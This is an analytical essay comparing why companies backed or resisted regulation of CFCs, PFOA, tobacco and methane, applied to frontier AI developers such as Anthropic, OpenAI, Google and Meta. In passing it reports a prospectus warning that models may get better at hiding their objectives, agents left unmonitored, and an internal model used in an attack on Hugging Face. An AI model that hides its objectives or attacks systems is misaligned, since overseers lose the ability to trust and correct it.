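|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed rule costs the company a little | 100 | 90 | 40 | q is above 1/6 |
| The rule creates a market for a profitable substitute | 100 | 105 | 40 | Always |
| Backing the rule means an admission that invites lawsuits | 100 | 60 | 40 | q is above 2/3 |

DuPont probably saw its position on CFCs in 1986 as close to the second row. PFOA resembled the third, with q near zero.

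The rule also shows why Philip Morris could change its position once its documents were public. In the third row, the admission costs the company 30, which it avoids by staying silent. If the evidence comes out anyway, the company loses that 30 whatever it does, so N falls to 70 and H to 10, while R stays at 60. The threat needed to justify backing regulation then drops from 2/3 to 10/60, or 1/6. Lawsuits therefore discourage a company from supporting regulation only if it can still avoid them.

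The biggest omission is that backing a rule may not secure it. If the attempt fails and leaves the company no worse off than if it had resisted, the threshold stays the same and backing is simply worth less. But support can also make a harsher rule more likely. Take the first row and suppose that q is 30%, so that resisting is worth 82. Backing gives the company a 50% chance of the mild rule, but if that fails, the chance of the harsher rule rises to 50%. Backing is then worth:

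0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 80

The company should resist, even though q is well above 1/6.

One oil company official feared that supporting federal limits on methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines, would bring "more regulation rather than less". *Breaking Ranks*, which draws on 71 confidential interviews, found this worry among oil executives and calls it precipitation risk. By contrast, DuPont's chairman Irving Shapiro, who helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, thought the law was "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had simply fought it, Maxwell and Briscoe report.

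The rule also adds profits from different years into one sum, although a company may care much more about the next few quarters. In *Fighting the Future*, Finnegan and Meckling (2026) compared American companies by how exposed they were to short-term investors, and found more opposition to climate policy among the most exposed. They argue that such companies can't accept costs now for gains later. DuPont's plan for CFC substitutes required spending hundreds of millions of dollars on new plants before the profits arrived, so impatient shareholders might have stopped it.

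Finally, the decision rule leaves out conscience. Managers who would give up 15 in profit to prevent the harm would back the regulation in the first row at any q, because 90 + 15 is more than 100. The best evidence of conviction would be a company backing a regulation that was likely to cost it money when nothing worse was coming, and none of the five cases clearly fits that description.

### Evidence that competitors' costs matter

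Kennard models two companies that sell the same product and try to influence a policymaker through campaign contributions. A stricter rule raises both companies' costs, though not equally. Each company's profit works out as:

profit = (a − 2 × own added cost + rival's added cost)² / 9

Here a reflects the size of the market. A rule raises a company's profit only if it adds less than half as much to the company's cost per unit as to its rival's. Suppose a is 100 and the rule adds $10 to the rival's cost. If it adds $4 to the company's own cost, profit rises from 1,111 to 1,156. If it adds $6, profit falls to 1,067, even though the rival loses more. A small cost advantage is not enough, which may be why many companies with slightly cleaner factories than their competitors still oppose environmental rules.

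Foreign competitors that escape the rule make the condition harder to meet. With N companies in the market, of which M are domestic, a domestic company gains only if:

own added cost < domestic rivals' average added cost × (M − 1) / N

The fraction is one half with two domestic companies and no imports, but falls to a quarter if two foreign companies also sell in the market. The same reasoning helps explain why DuPont, which had lost ground to European producers after the American aerosol ban, would support only a worldwide limit on CFCs.

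Kennard tested the idea on the 2009 bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions, starting with 8,216 listed companies in 276 industries. A company counted as a supporter only if it both disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. Kennard estimated competitors' costs from the share of them in places that relied heavily on coal for electricity and, separately, the share in places with coal reserves. The model controlled for market share, size, productivity and other characteristics.

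On either measure, a company whose competitors' expected costs were one standard deviation above average was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill than the typical company. For example, if 1% of typical companies lobbied for it, 1.7% of these companies would. The company's own expected costs made no significant difference. Investors also seem to have expected some manufacturers to benefit. In the days after the House passed the bill, manufacturers' share prices did worse than predicted on average, but in many industries a minority did better.

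Kennard describes the lobbying results as "purely correlational". Missing data reduced the sample to 2,722 companies for coal reserves and 531 for coal power, and a company's recorded address may not be where it makes its products. The study is good evidence that competition affects which companies support a rule, but it has no data on what companies' own scientists had told them, so it can't show whether research also had an effect.

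### Evidence on hedging

Meckling puts more weight on political pressure. He applied his typology of companies' positions to one case, the creation of the European Union's emissions trading scheme, and concluded that hedging (supporting a milder rule to avoid a costlier one) was becoming more common. His earlier paper, *The Globalization of Carbon Trading*, suggests that hedging can work. Businesses could not prevent mandatory limits on emissions, but a coalition of energy companies and heavy manufacturers helped steer governments toward cheaper, market-based ones.

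The typology fits the oil companies in the 1990s well. All of them expected to lose from strict limits, but BP and Shell felt more pressure than Exxon, and hedged. The reasoning becomes circular if the pressure on a company is inferred from what it did. Levy and Kolk reduce this risk by tracing the pressure to separate factors, the company's history and the politics of its home country. The typology is less useful for PFOA, because no one had proposed a rule for DuPont to oppose.

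Vormedal, Gulbrandsen and Skjærseth (2020), in *Big Oil and Climate Regulation*, dispute the hedging explanation for the oil companies' later support for a carbon tax. ExxonMobil and others joined the Climate Leadership Council in 2017, when the Trump administration was removing climate rules, so there was little to hedge against. They argue that the companies supported the tax because they wanted to sell more natural gas. If a coal plant emits one ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a gas plant emits half a ton, a tax of $40 per ton adds $40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and $20 to the cost of one from gas.

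Their evidence includes production figures and investor presentations from eight companies, and interviews with three managers at one of them. It shows convincingly that a moderate carbon tax could have helped the companies' gas businesses. It is weaker on why they endorsed this particular tax, because a company risks little by endorsing a tax that has almost no chance of passing.

The methane rules are a better test, because companies took positions on nearly the same policy under three presidents. *Breaking Ranks* reports that under Obama, the industry's trade associations and more than 30 companies opposed the federal rules or asked for weaker ones. While Trump was repealing the rules, 12 companies, including ExxonMobil, BP and Shell, endorsed federal regulation. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, joined them in 2021, when Biden was in office and new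 rules were on the way.

The trade association's late change looks like hedging, but the 12 companies changed their position while the threat was receding. By then leaks had become cheaper to find and fix. Some companies were already reducing them, partly under pressure from investors, and wanted one national standard instead of different state rules. They also worried that careless competitors were damaging the reputation of natural gas. A few may have been preparing for the next administration, and the interviews don't show how strict a rule they would have accepted. Even so, the episode is decent evidence that companies sometimes support regulation without an immediate threat, provided it costs them little.

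### What the research itself changed

Internal research probably affected the timing of DuPont's decisions on CFCs more than their direction. But it may have had some independent influence, because DuPont's managers had believed for a decade that activists exaggerated the danger, and they could dismiss an environmental group more easily than their own scientists.

After DuPont committed itself to substitutes, it also used research to justify its support for regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe note that the company had once emphasized the uncertainties about ozone loss but now emphasized the risks of delay. The new emphasis suited DuPont, but it was also accurate, because the science had become stronger in the meantime.

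In the other cases, the research had less effect. DuPont's studies of PFOA led it to move women out of the unit and limit employees' exposure, but not to reduce its emissions. Exxon's climate research had no visible effect on its lobbying in the 1990s. Philip Morris's nicotine experiments led it to close the laboratory, but did not influence its decision to seek regulation 16 years later. Meta paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram only after its surveys leaked.

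Of these companies, 3M came closest to giving up a product because of its own data when it withdrew from PFOS in 2000. But by then the EPA had the data and was negotiating with the company, and 3M didn't ask for a rule that would have bound DuPont too.

There is no clear case of a company backing a binding rule that would lose it money because its own scientists had persuaded it. Research by outsiders had more effect, mostly by alarming the public and giving governments a reason to act. That made regulation more likely, which changed what was profitable for companies.

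### Who could overrule the scientists

Researchers at some companies that resisted regulation also had access to senior managers, so access doesn't separate them from the companies that backed it. Exxon's James Black briefed the management committee in 1977. DuPont executives who met about PFOA in 1984 understood that the company's medical and legal departments favored stopping, and overruled them. Philip Morris's president visited Victor DeNoble's laboratory a few months before the company shut it down.

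Another difference, which may have mattered more, is that Mac McFarland worked at DuPont but also sat on the Ozone Trends Panel, whose findings would become public whatever DuPont thought of them. His managers could have rejected his advice to stop making CFCs, but they could not have suppressed the evidence for it. DeNoble's managers could do both, as could those of the DuPont scientists who studied PFOA.

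Lawyers had the most power at companies that feared lawsuits. Tobacco lawyers decided what scientists could study and publish, and Meta's lawyers screened some research on children. DuPont's Freon division had little to fear from lawsuits. Its environmental manager, Joe Steed, worked on both the science and the company's political strategy, which probably helped his conclusions reach decision-makers quickly.

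Maxwell and Briscoe also give some credit to the external affairs department. Shapiro had built up DuPont's contacts with regulators, and in 1980 the company broke with the rest of the chemical industry to endorse a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned hazardous waste. Yet only four years later, DuPont decided to go on releasing PFOA. An external affairs department that cooperates with regulators can help a company act on a danger they know about, but it does little good if nobody tells them about the danger.

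### The missing cases

Most internal documents become public because someone sued, so the record contains far more concealment than quiet cooperation. The Tennants' lawsuit produced the PFOA files, and the 1998 tobacco settlement released that industry's documents. A company that finds a danger, reports it and fixes the product rarely ends up in court, and historians have little reason to write about it.

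Documents exposed by lawsuits could make concealment look much more common than it is. Suppose 100 companies discover that a product is dangerous, and 80 cooperate with regulators while 20 conceal the finding. If lawsuits expose the files of half the concealers and one in 20 of the cooperators, the public would see documents from 14 companies. Ten of those 14, or 71%, would have concealed the finding, compared with 20% of all the companies.

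Support for regulation can be just as hard to see. *Breaking Ranks* found that a few oil and gas companies privately favored methane rules under Obama but never said so in public, partly because they didn't want to lose influence in their trade associations. Anyone relying on public statements would have counted them as opponents.

The five cases also leave out companies that successfully concealed their findings. The EPA's 1991 amnesty brought in 11,000 reports of chemical risks, most of which would presumably have stayed in company files without it. Nobody knows how many companies still kept quiet, so the five cases are almost no guide to how common either response is.

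Selection also affects the apparent link between liability and concealment. Plaintiffs sue when they can identify victims and expect large awards, so the companies whose secrets come out are mostly those facing high liability. Companies that faced little liability may have hidden just as much without anyone obtaining their files.

The evidence about DuPont's two decisions also comes from different kinds of sources. Much of the inside account of the CFC decision comes from interviews with DuPont officials, such as those Maxwell and Briscoe thank for volunteering their time and knowledge. The account of PFOA comes from documents that DuPont had to hand over. People who agree to an interview can leave out what embarrasses them, so part of the contrast between the two decisions may reflect how outsiders learned about them. DuPont still acted differently in the two cases, since it publicly supported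 limits on CFCs but withheld its findings on PFOA from regulators.

Comparisons over time are more reliable when the same kind of evidence covers each period. Philip Morris's files include its planning before and after it began asking for regulation, and the methane interviews cover companies' positions under all three administrations. In both cases, the companies changed their position without their own scientists making any major new discovery about the product's danger.

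## How far the conditions hold for frontier AI developers

The four conditions predict that AI developers will accept rules that leave their models on the market and resist rules that would stop them from building better ones. Most developers have behaved roughly that way. Anthropic is the hardest to explain, because it has asked for limits on work that its business plan depends on.

### Substitutes

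DuPont could accept a phase-out of CFCs because they were 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the replacements at several times the price. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides access to their models, and neither has a replacement product ready.

A safer model is the same product with better safeguards, not a substitute like DuPont's. Developers could still sell it under a law requiring those safeguards, so they don't need a substitute to accept audits and evaluations, just as Philip Morris didn't need one to accept FDA regulation. A slowdown would affect them differently because it would restrict the next model, and they would have to rely on revenue from the current one for longer.

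Anthropic would find a long freeze difficult. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic could use some of that computing power to run existing models, and more people might pay for them, but it has bet on growth that a long freeze would endanger. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus, the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November would delay this plan by months but otherwise leave it intact, which may be why he could propose it.

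Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal and Meta has resisted almost every rule on frontier AI, even though both earn most of their money from advertising. A strict rule on frontier models would threaten a smaller share of their income than it would for developers that mainly sell AI, so these two would be the most willing to accept regulation if substitutes determined a company's position. They may not see AI as a separate product they could give up, since it increasingly runs their search engines, feeds and advertising.

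Developers might also try to make money from safety. Customers who prefer safer models are a more promising source of income than evaluations, and they would help the "race to the top" that Amodei wants. If a law required independent evaluators, the money for evaluations would go to outside organizations such as METR, because a developer can't credibly audit itself or its competitors.

A binding rule would weaken that advantage. If a company could charge 5% more than its rivals because of its reputation for safety, it would lose that premium once a law convinced buyers that every model was safe. A company that cared only about the premium would publish a lot about safety and oppose a strict common standard. Caution can also drive customers away. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that some customers might delay or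 cancel purchases because of its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

### Position against competitors

Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out. Whether this is true depends on the rule.

| Rule | Who would gain on rivals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption below $500 million in revenue | Smaller developers | They avoid the cost |
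| Required outside evaluators | Anthropic and the largest companies | Anthropic already works with them, and a fixed cost matters less to a large company |
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Companies just behind the leader, and any the rule doesn't cover | They lose less, or nothing |
| Government power to block releases | Companies that run models on their own servers | They can fix or withdraw a model later, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded |

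If a year of evaluations costs $15 million, that is 3% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.03% for one with $50 billion in revenue. The rule would therefore hurt medium-sized developers most. It would not keep out startups, because their revenue is below the threshold.

A developer gains less from a rule that burdens its domestic rivals if foreign competitors escape the rule. In Kennard's model of competing firms, when four American developers are the only competitors, one of them gains from a rule that raises its own costs by less than three-quarters as much as it raises each rival's. If four Chinese developers exempt from the rule also compete, the fraction falls to three-eighths. Anthropic would gain from an evaluator requirement in either case, because its added cost is close to zero. It wouldn't gain from a speed limit in either case, because the wait would cost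 it at least as much as it would cost any other developer.

Waiting also gives Chinese companies and the makers of freely downloadable models time to catch up. Even so, the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The suspicion is understandable because the tighter chip export controls he supports would slow Chinese developers whether or not China agreed to anything. European chemical companies were similarly suspicious of DuPont in 1986.

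Like DuPont, the AI companies have asked for a worldwide rule. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared before the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026 (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Amodei called for common testing standards and a way to verify what models can do. The argument for a worldwide rule is as sound as DuPont's was, because a dangerous model can do damage far from the country where it was built, and a limit in only one country helps developers in the others.

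DuPont's request was a more serious commitment than an AI developer's endorsement of a global rule is now. In 1986 the American government was pressing for an ozone treaty, and governments could measure CFC production in tons. AI developers don't yet agree on how to measure capability, and in 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI through a "new global governance structure". Endorsing a global rule that the United States opposes commits a company to little for now, just as supporting a carbon tax committed ExxonMobil to little. Support for a state bill that might pass is better evidence of what a company will accept.

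### Liability and investors

Most injury lawsuits against AI developers concern chatbots' effects on individual users. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes a group of cases in San Francisco that blame ChatGPT for self-harm and suicide. The cases will test whether the law can hold a frontier developer responsible. One plaintiff is Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son died. His suit is one of three that Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced in October.

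Eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in the same week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the states' claims resemble those Meta had settled with attorneys general in August. Google has faced such claims too. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle suits by families of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves.

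Legislators have proposed making these cases easier to bring. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

OpenAI therefore has identifiable victims, as DuPont did with PFOA, and the liability condition predicts that it will hide what it learns about them. It has not always done so. In October 2025, two months after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his suicide, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI volunteered this figure even though it was damaging, but nobody outside the company can tell what else it has found.

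Liability is a weaker influence for catastrophes because no company could pay for the damage, and harm beyond what a company can pay adds nothing to its financial reasons for care. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not be able to cover a catastrophic incident. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would cover about a third of the damage if a swarm of its agents did $400 billion worth.

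Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave it a new reason to disclose dangers. The risk section of its prospectus is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" as they get better at hiding their objectives.

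American law makes a company liable for important errors and omissions in a prospectus, even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone. Investors can recover up to the amount the shares have fallen below the offering price, unless the company proves that something else caused the fall. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If an undisclosed danger came out and the shares fell to $60, the company could owe $23 a share, or $2.3 billion for every 100 million shares.

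Warning investors about a long list of possible harms gives a company some legal protection, but less once those harms have happened. Facebook's investors sued over a warning that described misuse of users' data as hypothetical when the company already knew of a major case, and in 2024 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that let them proceed. Anthropic's risk researchers will often be the first to know when a possible harm has happened, so securities lawyers now have a reason to read their work. Tobacco lawyers also read company research, which led to less of it, but securities law at least penalizes a company for leaving such a finding out of its disclosures.

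This duty protects investors, and it covers a danger to the public only if that danger might affect the share price. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in the filing, treated alignment as a fairly ordinary problem and played down its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic therefore gave investors a calmer account than Amodei had given the public six weeks earlier.

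Whether published risk research protects a company depends on who is suing:

- Investors and attorneys general who allege deception have a weaker case against a company that published its findings.
- Injured users may argue that nobody warned them. A risk report is a poor defense, since few teenagers read 186-page documents.
- Bystanders, such as a company that a model has hacked, never accepted the risk. To them the report is evidence that the developer foresaw the danger.

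Redactions reduce even the first kind of protection. METR found the internal version of Anthropic's August report more worrying than the public one, and a court could order the company to hand over the full text.

### The threat of a harsher rule

The harshest proposal in Congress is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is broad enough that prosecutors might apply it to models already on sale.

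Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

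Even a small chance of such a law can make a mild one attractive. Suppose a developer would earn 100 with no rule, 98 under a transparency law, 85 under a pacing law and 20 under the ban. If supporting a milder law would head off the ban, the threat needed to justify that support is:

transparency law: (100 − 98) / (100 − 20) = 2.5%

pacing law: (100 − 85) / (100 − 20) ≈ 19%

Fear of the ban could explain why any large developer would support transparency laws, but it could explain support for pacing only among developers that take the ban seriously.

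OpenAI's conduct fits this condition best, since the company backed an annual audit in Illinois while opposing more demanding evaluations in Massachusetts. Anthropic's conduct fits less well. The company endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, two months after the Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws, when the larger question in Washington was whether to have any rules. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared 11 days before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, though he could have anticipated such proposals. Google and Meta may trust the White House to protect them, as Exxon trusted the Senate in 1997.

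Developers also have a selfish reason to want rules on one another. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt its business, as Ortutay reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Suppose that each of five developers has a 2% chance per year of an accident bad enough to bring a harsh law:

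chance of at least one accident = 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If one developer eliminated its own risk, the chance would fall only to 7.8%. Most of the danger to a careful company comes from the others, and only a rule that binds them can reduce it. Oil companies had a similar motive for supporting regulation when they worried that careless competitors' methane leaks were damaging natural gas's reputation.

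### What the older cases lack

Amodei and Altman were concerned about AI's dangers before their companies existed, whereas no DuPont executive campaigned against CFCs before joining DuPont. Amodei was working on AI's dangers by 2016, five years before he helped to found Anthropic. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The LessWrong essay *reverse regulatory capture* proposes judging people's motives by whether their public comments changed once they had a profit incentive.

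Both men pass that test reasonably well, but passing it proves less than it seems to. OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts proposal despite Altman's early warning. People who believe AI is dangerous can still race to build it if they also believe their competitors would be less careful.

AI researchers are also much freer to speak than Victor DeNoble was at Philip Morris. Trent reports that days before Amodei's September essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building these systems believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act while still employed. These people have scarce skills and can find other jobs, and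 Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks. Such companies have more trouble keeping secrets, which makes a campaign like the tobacco industry's less practical.

Shareholders have less power over Anthropic than its staff does. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that the company warned investors that replacing directors may be difficult. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely through a special share. Such control protects Anthropic from the impatient investors that Finnegan and Meckling associate with opposition to climate policy, but it does not guarantee how the founders will use their freedom. Mark Zuckerberg has the same kind of control at Meta.

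The worst harms from AI are still forecasts, as was most of the harm from CFCs in 1986. But chemists could calculate the ozone loss from a given level of production, whereas Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity is a personal judgment. The forecasts may also help sales, because a model that could cause a catastrophe sounds powerful enough to be worth buying, whereas no cigarette company ever profited from saying that its product caused cancer. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought both companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

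Anthropic admitted leaving agents unmonitored, and Google described a botched training run. Advertising doesn't explain these disclosures, because they made the companies look careless. They are better evidence of honesty than warnings about extinction, since advertising would explain why a company publishes frightening claims about what its models can do.

Finally, outsiders can repeat some of the research. Anyone with an account can test a released model, so a developer that lied about how the model behaves would risk exposure. But outsiders can't test a model that the company keeps for its own use, such as Anthropic's Model 2 or the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, unless the company gives an evaluator access. Without that access, the developer holds the evidence, as DuPont and 3M did with PFOA.

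### Research on regulatory capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions about how the industry influences American policy. By their definition, successful lobbying for a rule is not regulatory capture if the rule is good for the public.

Most of those interviewed feared weak regulation or none, rather than excessive rules that would shut out competitors. Only three discussed using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said AI developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, which is no longer true. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters when Amodei called for a slowdown. The second said regulatory barriers are irrelevant when a training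 run costs a billion dollars, an argument that holds up better today.

A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. SB 53, which required little change from Anthropic, fits that description. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said the industry exerts influence through agenda-setting, and they gave companies' voluntary safety policies as an example. Wei and colleagues add that this kind of influence isn't always harmful. They also report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill is a fairly good example.

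The interviews took place in early 2024, before the fight over SB 1047, and included nobody then working for a developer of general AI models. They record what informed outsiders believed, which may differ from what companies did.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. They found 249 instances of what they call corporate capture in 100 articles published around the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international summits. One of the most common kinds was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The counts depend on what journalists chose to report, but like the interviews, they indicate that the industry has mostly pushed for less regulation.

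Regulators' dependence on companies for expertise makes the problem worse, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues. Anthropic's leaked draft, which legislators had asked for, is an example. Groups outside the AI industry might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who could use a central agency to protect their incomes.

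Anthropic's defenders reply, correctly, that the rules it seeks would bind Anthropic first. This counts against the cruder accusations, but a rule can bind a company without burdening it. A better test is whether the rule removes an option the company would like to keep. SB 53 removed very few such options. A law based on Amodei's November principles would remove the option of dropping the 14-day wait, which he still calls an experiment, and would let the government stop Anthropic from training a model.

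Accusations of regulatory capture deserve the same suspicion as requests for regulation, because companies that want no rules benefit from making such accusations. Wei and colleagues cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one accuser that seemed to be serving its own interests.

### Signs that would separate conviction from interest

Anthropic would currently take many of the same actions whether it acted from conviction or self-interest, and so would OpenAI, to a lesser extent. The two motives would lead to different actions in the situations below, all of which outsiders can observe at least in part.

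| What to watch | Points to conviction | Points to interest |
|---|---|---|
| Bill text the company shares privately | Matches its public proposals | Adds exemptions or overrides stricter state laws |
| Rules that would cost it more than its rivals | Lobbies for them | Supports only rules it already meets |
| Voluntary delays that competitors don't copy | Keeps them | Drops them when it falls behind |
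| Findings that would hurt sales | Publishes them before outsiders discover them | Publishes mainly proof of how powerful its models are |
| Outside evaluators | Accepts ones it can't choose, dismiss or redact | Prefers ones it pays and can overrule |
| A decline in the threat of regulation | Keeps lobbying | Loses interest |
| Warnings to investors | As serious as those to the public | Noticeably calmer |

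The third sign is the hardest to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic indicated in its October prospectus that, apart from working with embedded evaluators, it would pace its work only if the whole industry did. The next month it adopted the 14-day wait and postponed a training run on its own, which was slightly more than it had told investors to expect. If it later dropped the wait, the reason could be money or a sincere belief that less careful companies were about to take the lead. The first two signs are less ambiguous because a company's beliefs about its rivals don't require it to say one thing in public and draft another in private.

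Some of this evidence should arrive soon. If the Massachusetts bill expires on January 5, 2027, Anthropic will have to decide how much effort to put into reviving a rule that its largest competitors oppose. OpenAI says it would rather have one consistent standard than a different law in each state. It could show that it means this by supporting a federal law that requires evaluations as often as the Massachusetts proposal does. Google could do the same, and Meta could start by naming a binding rule on frontier models that it would support.
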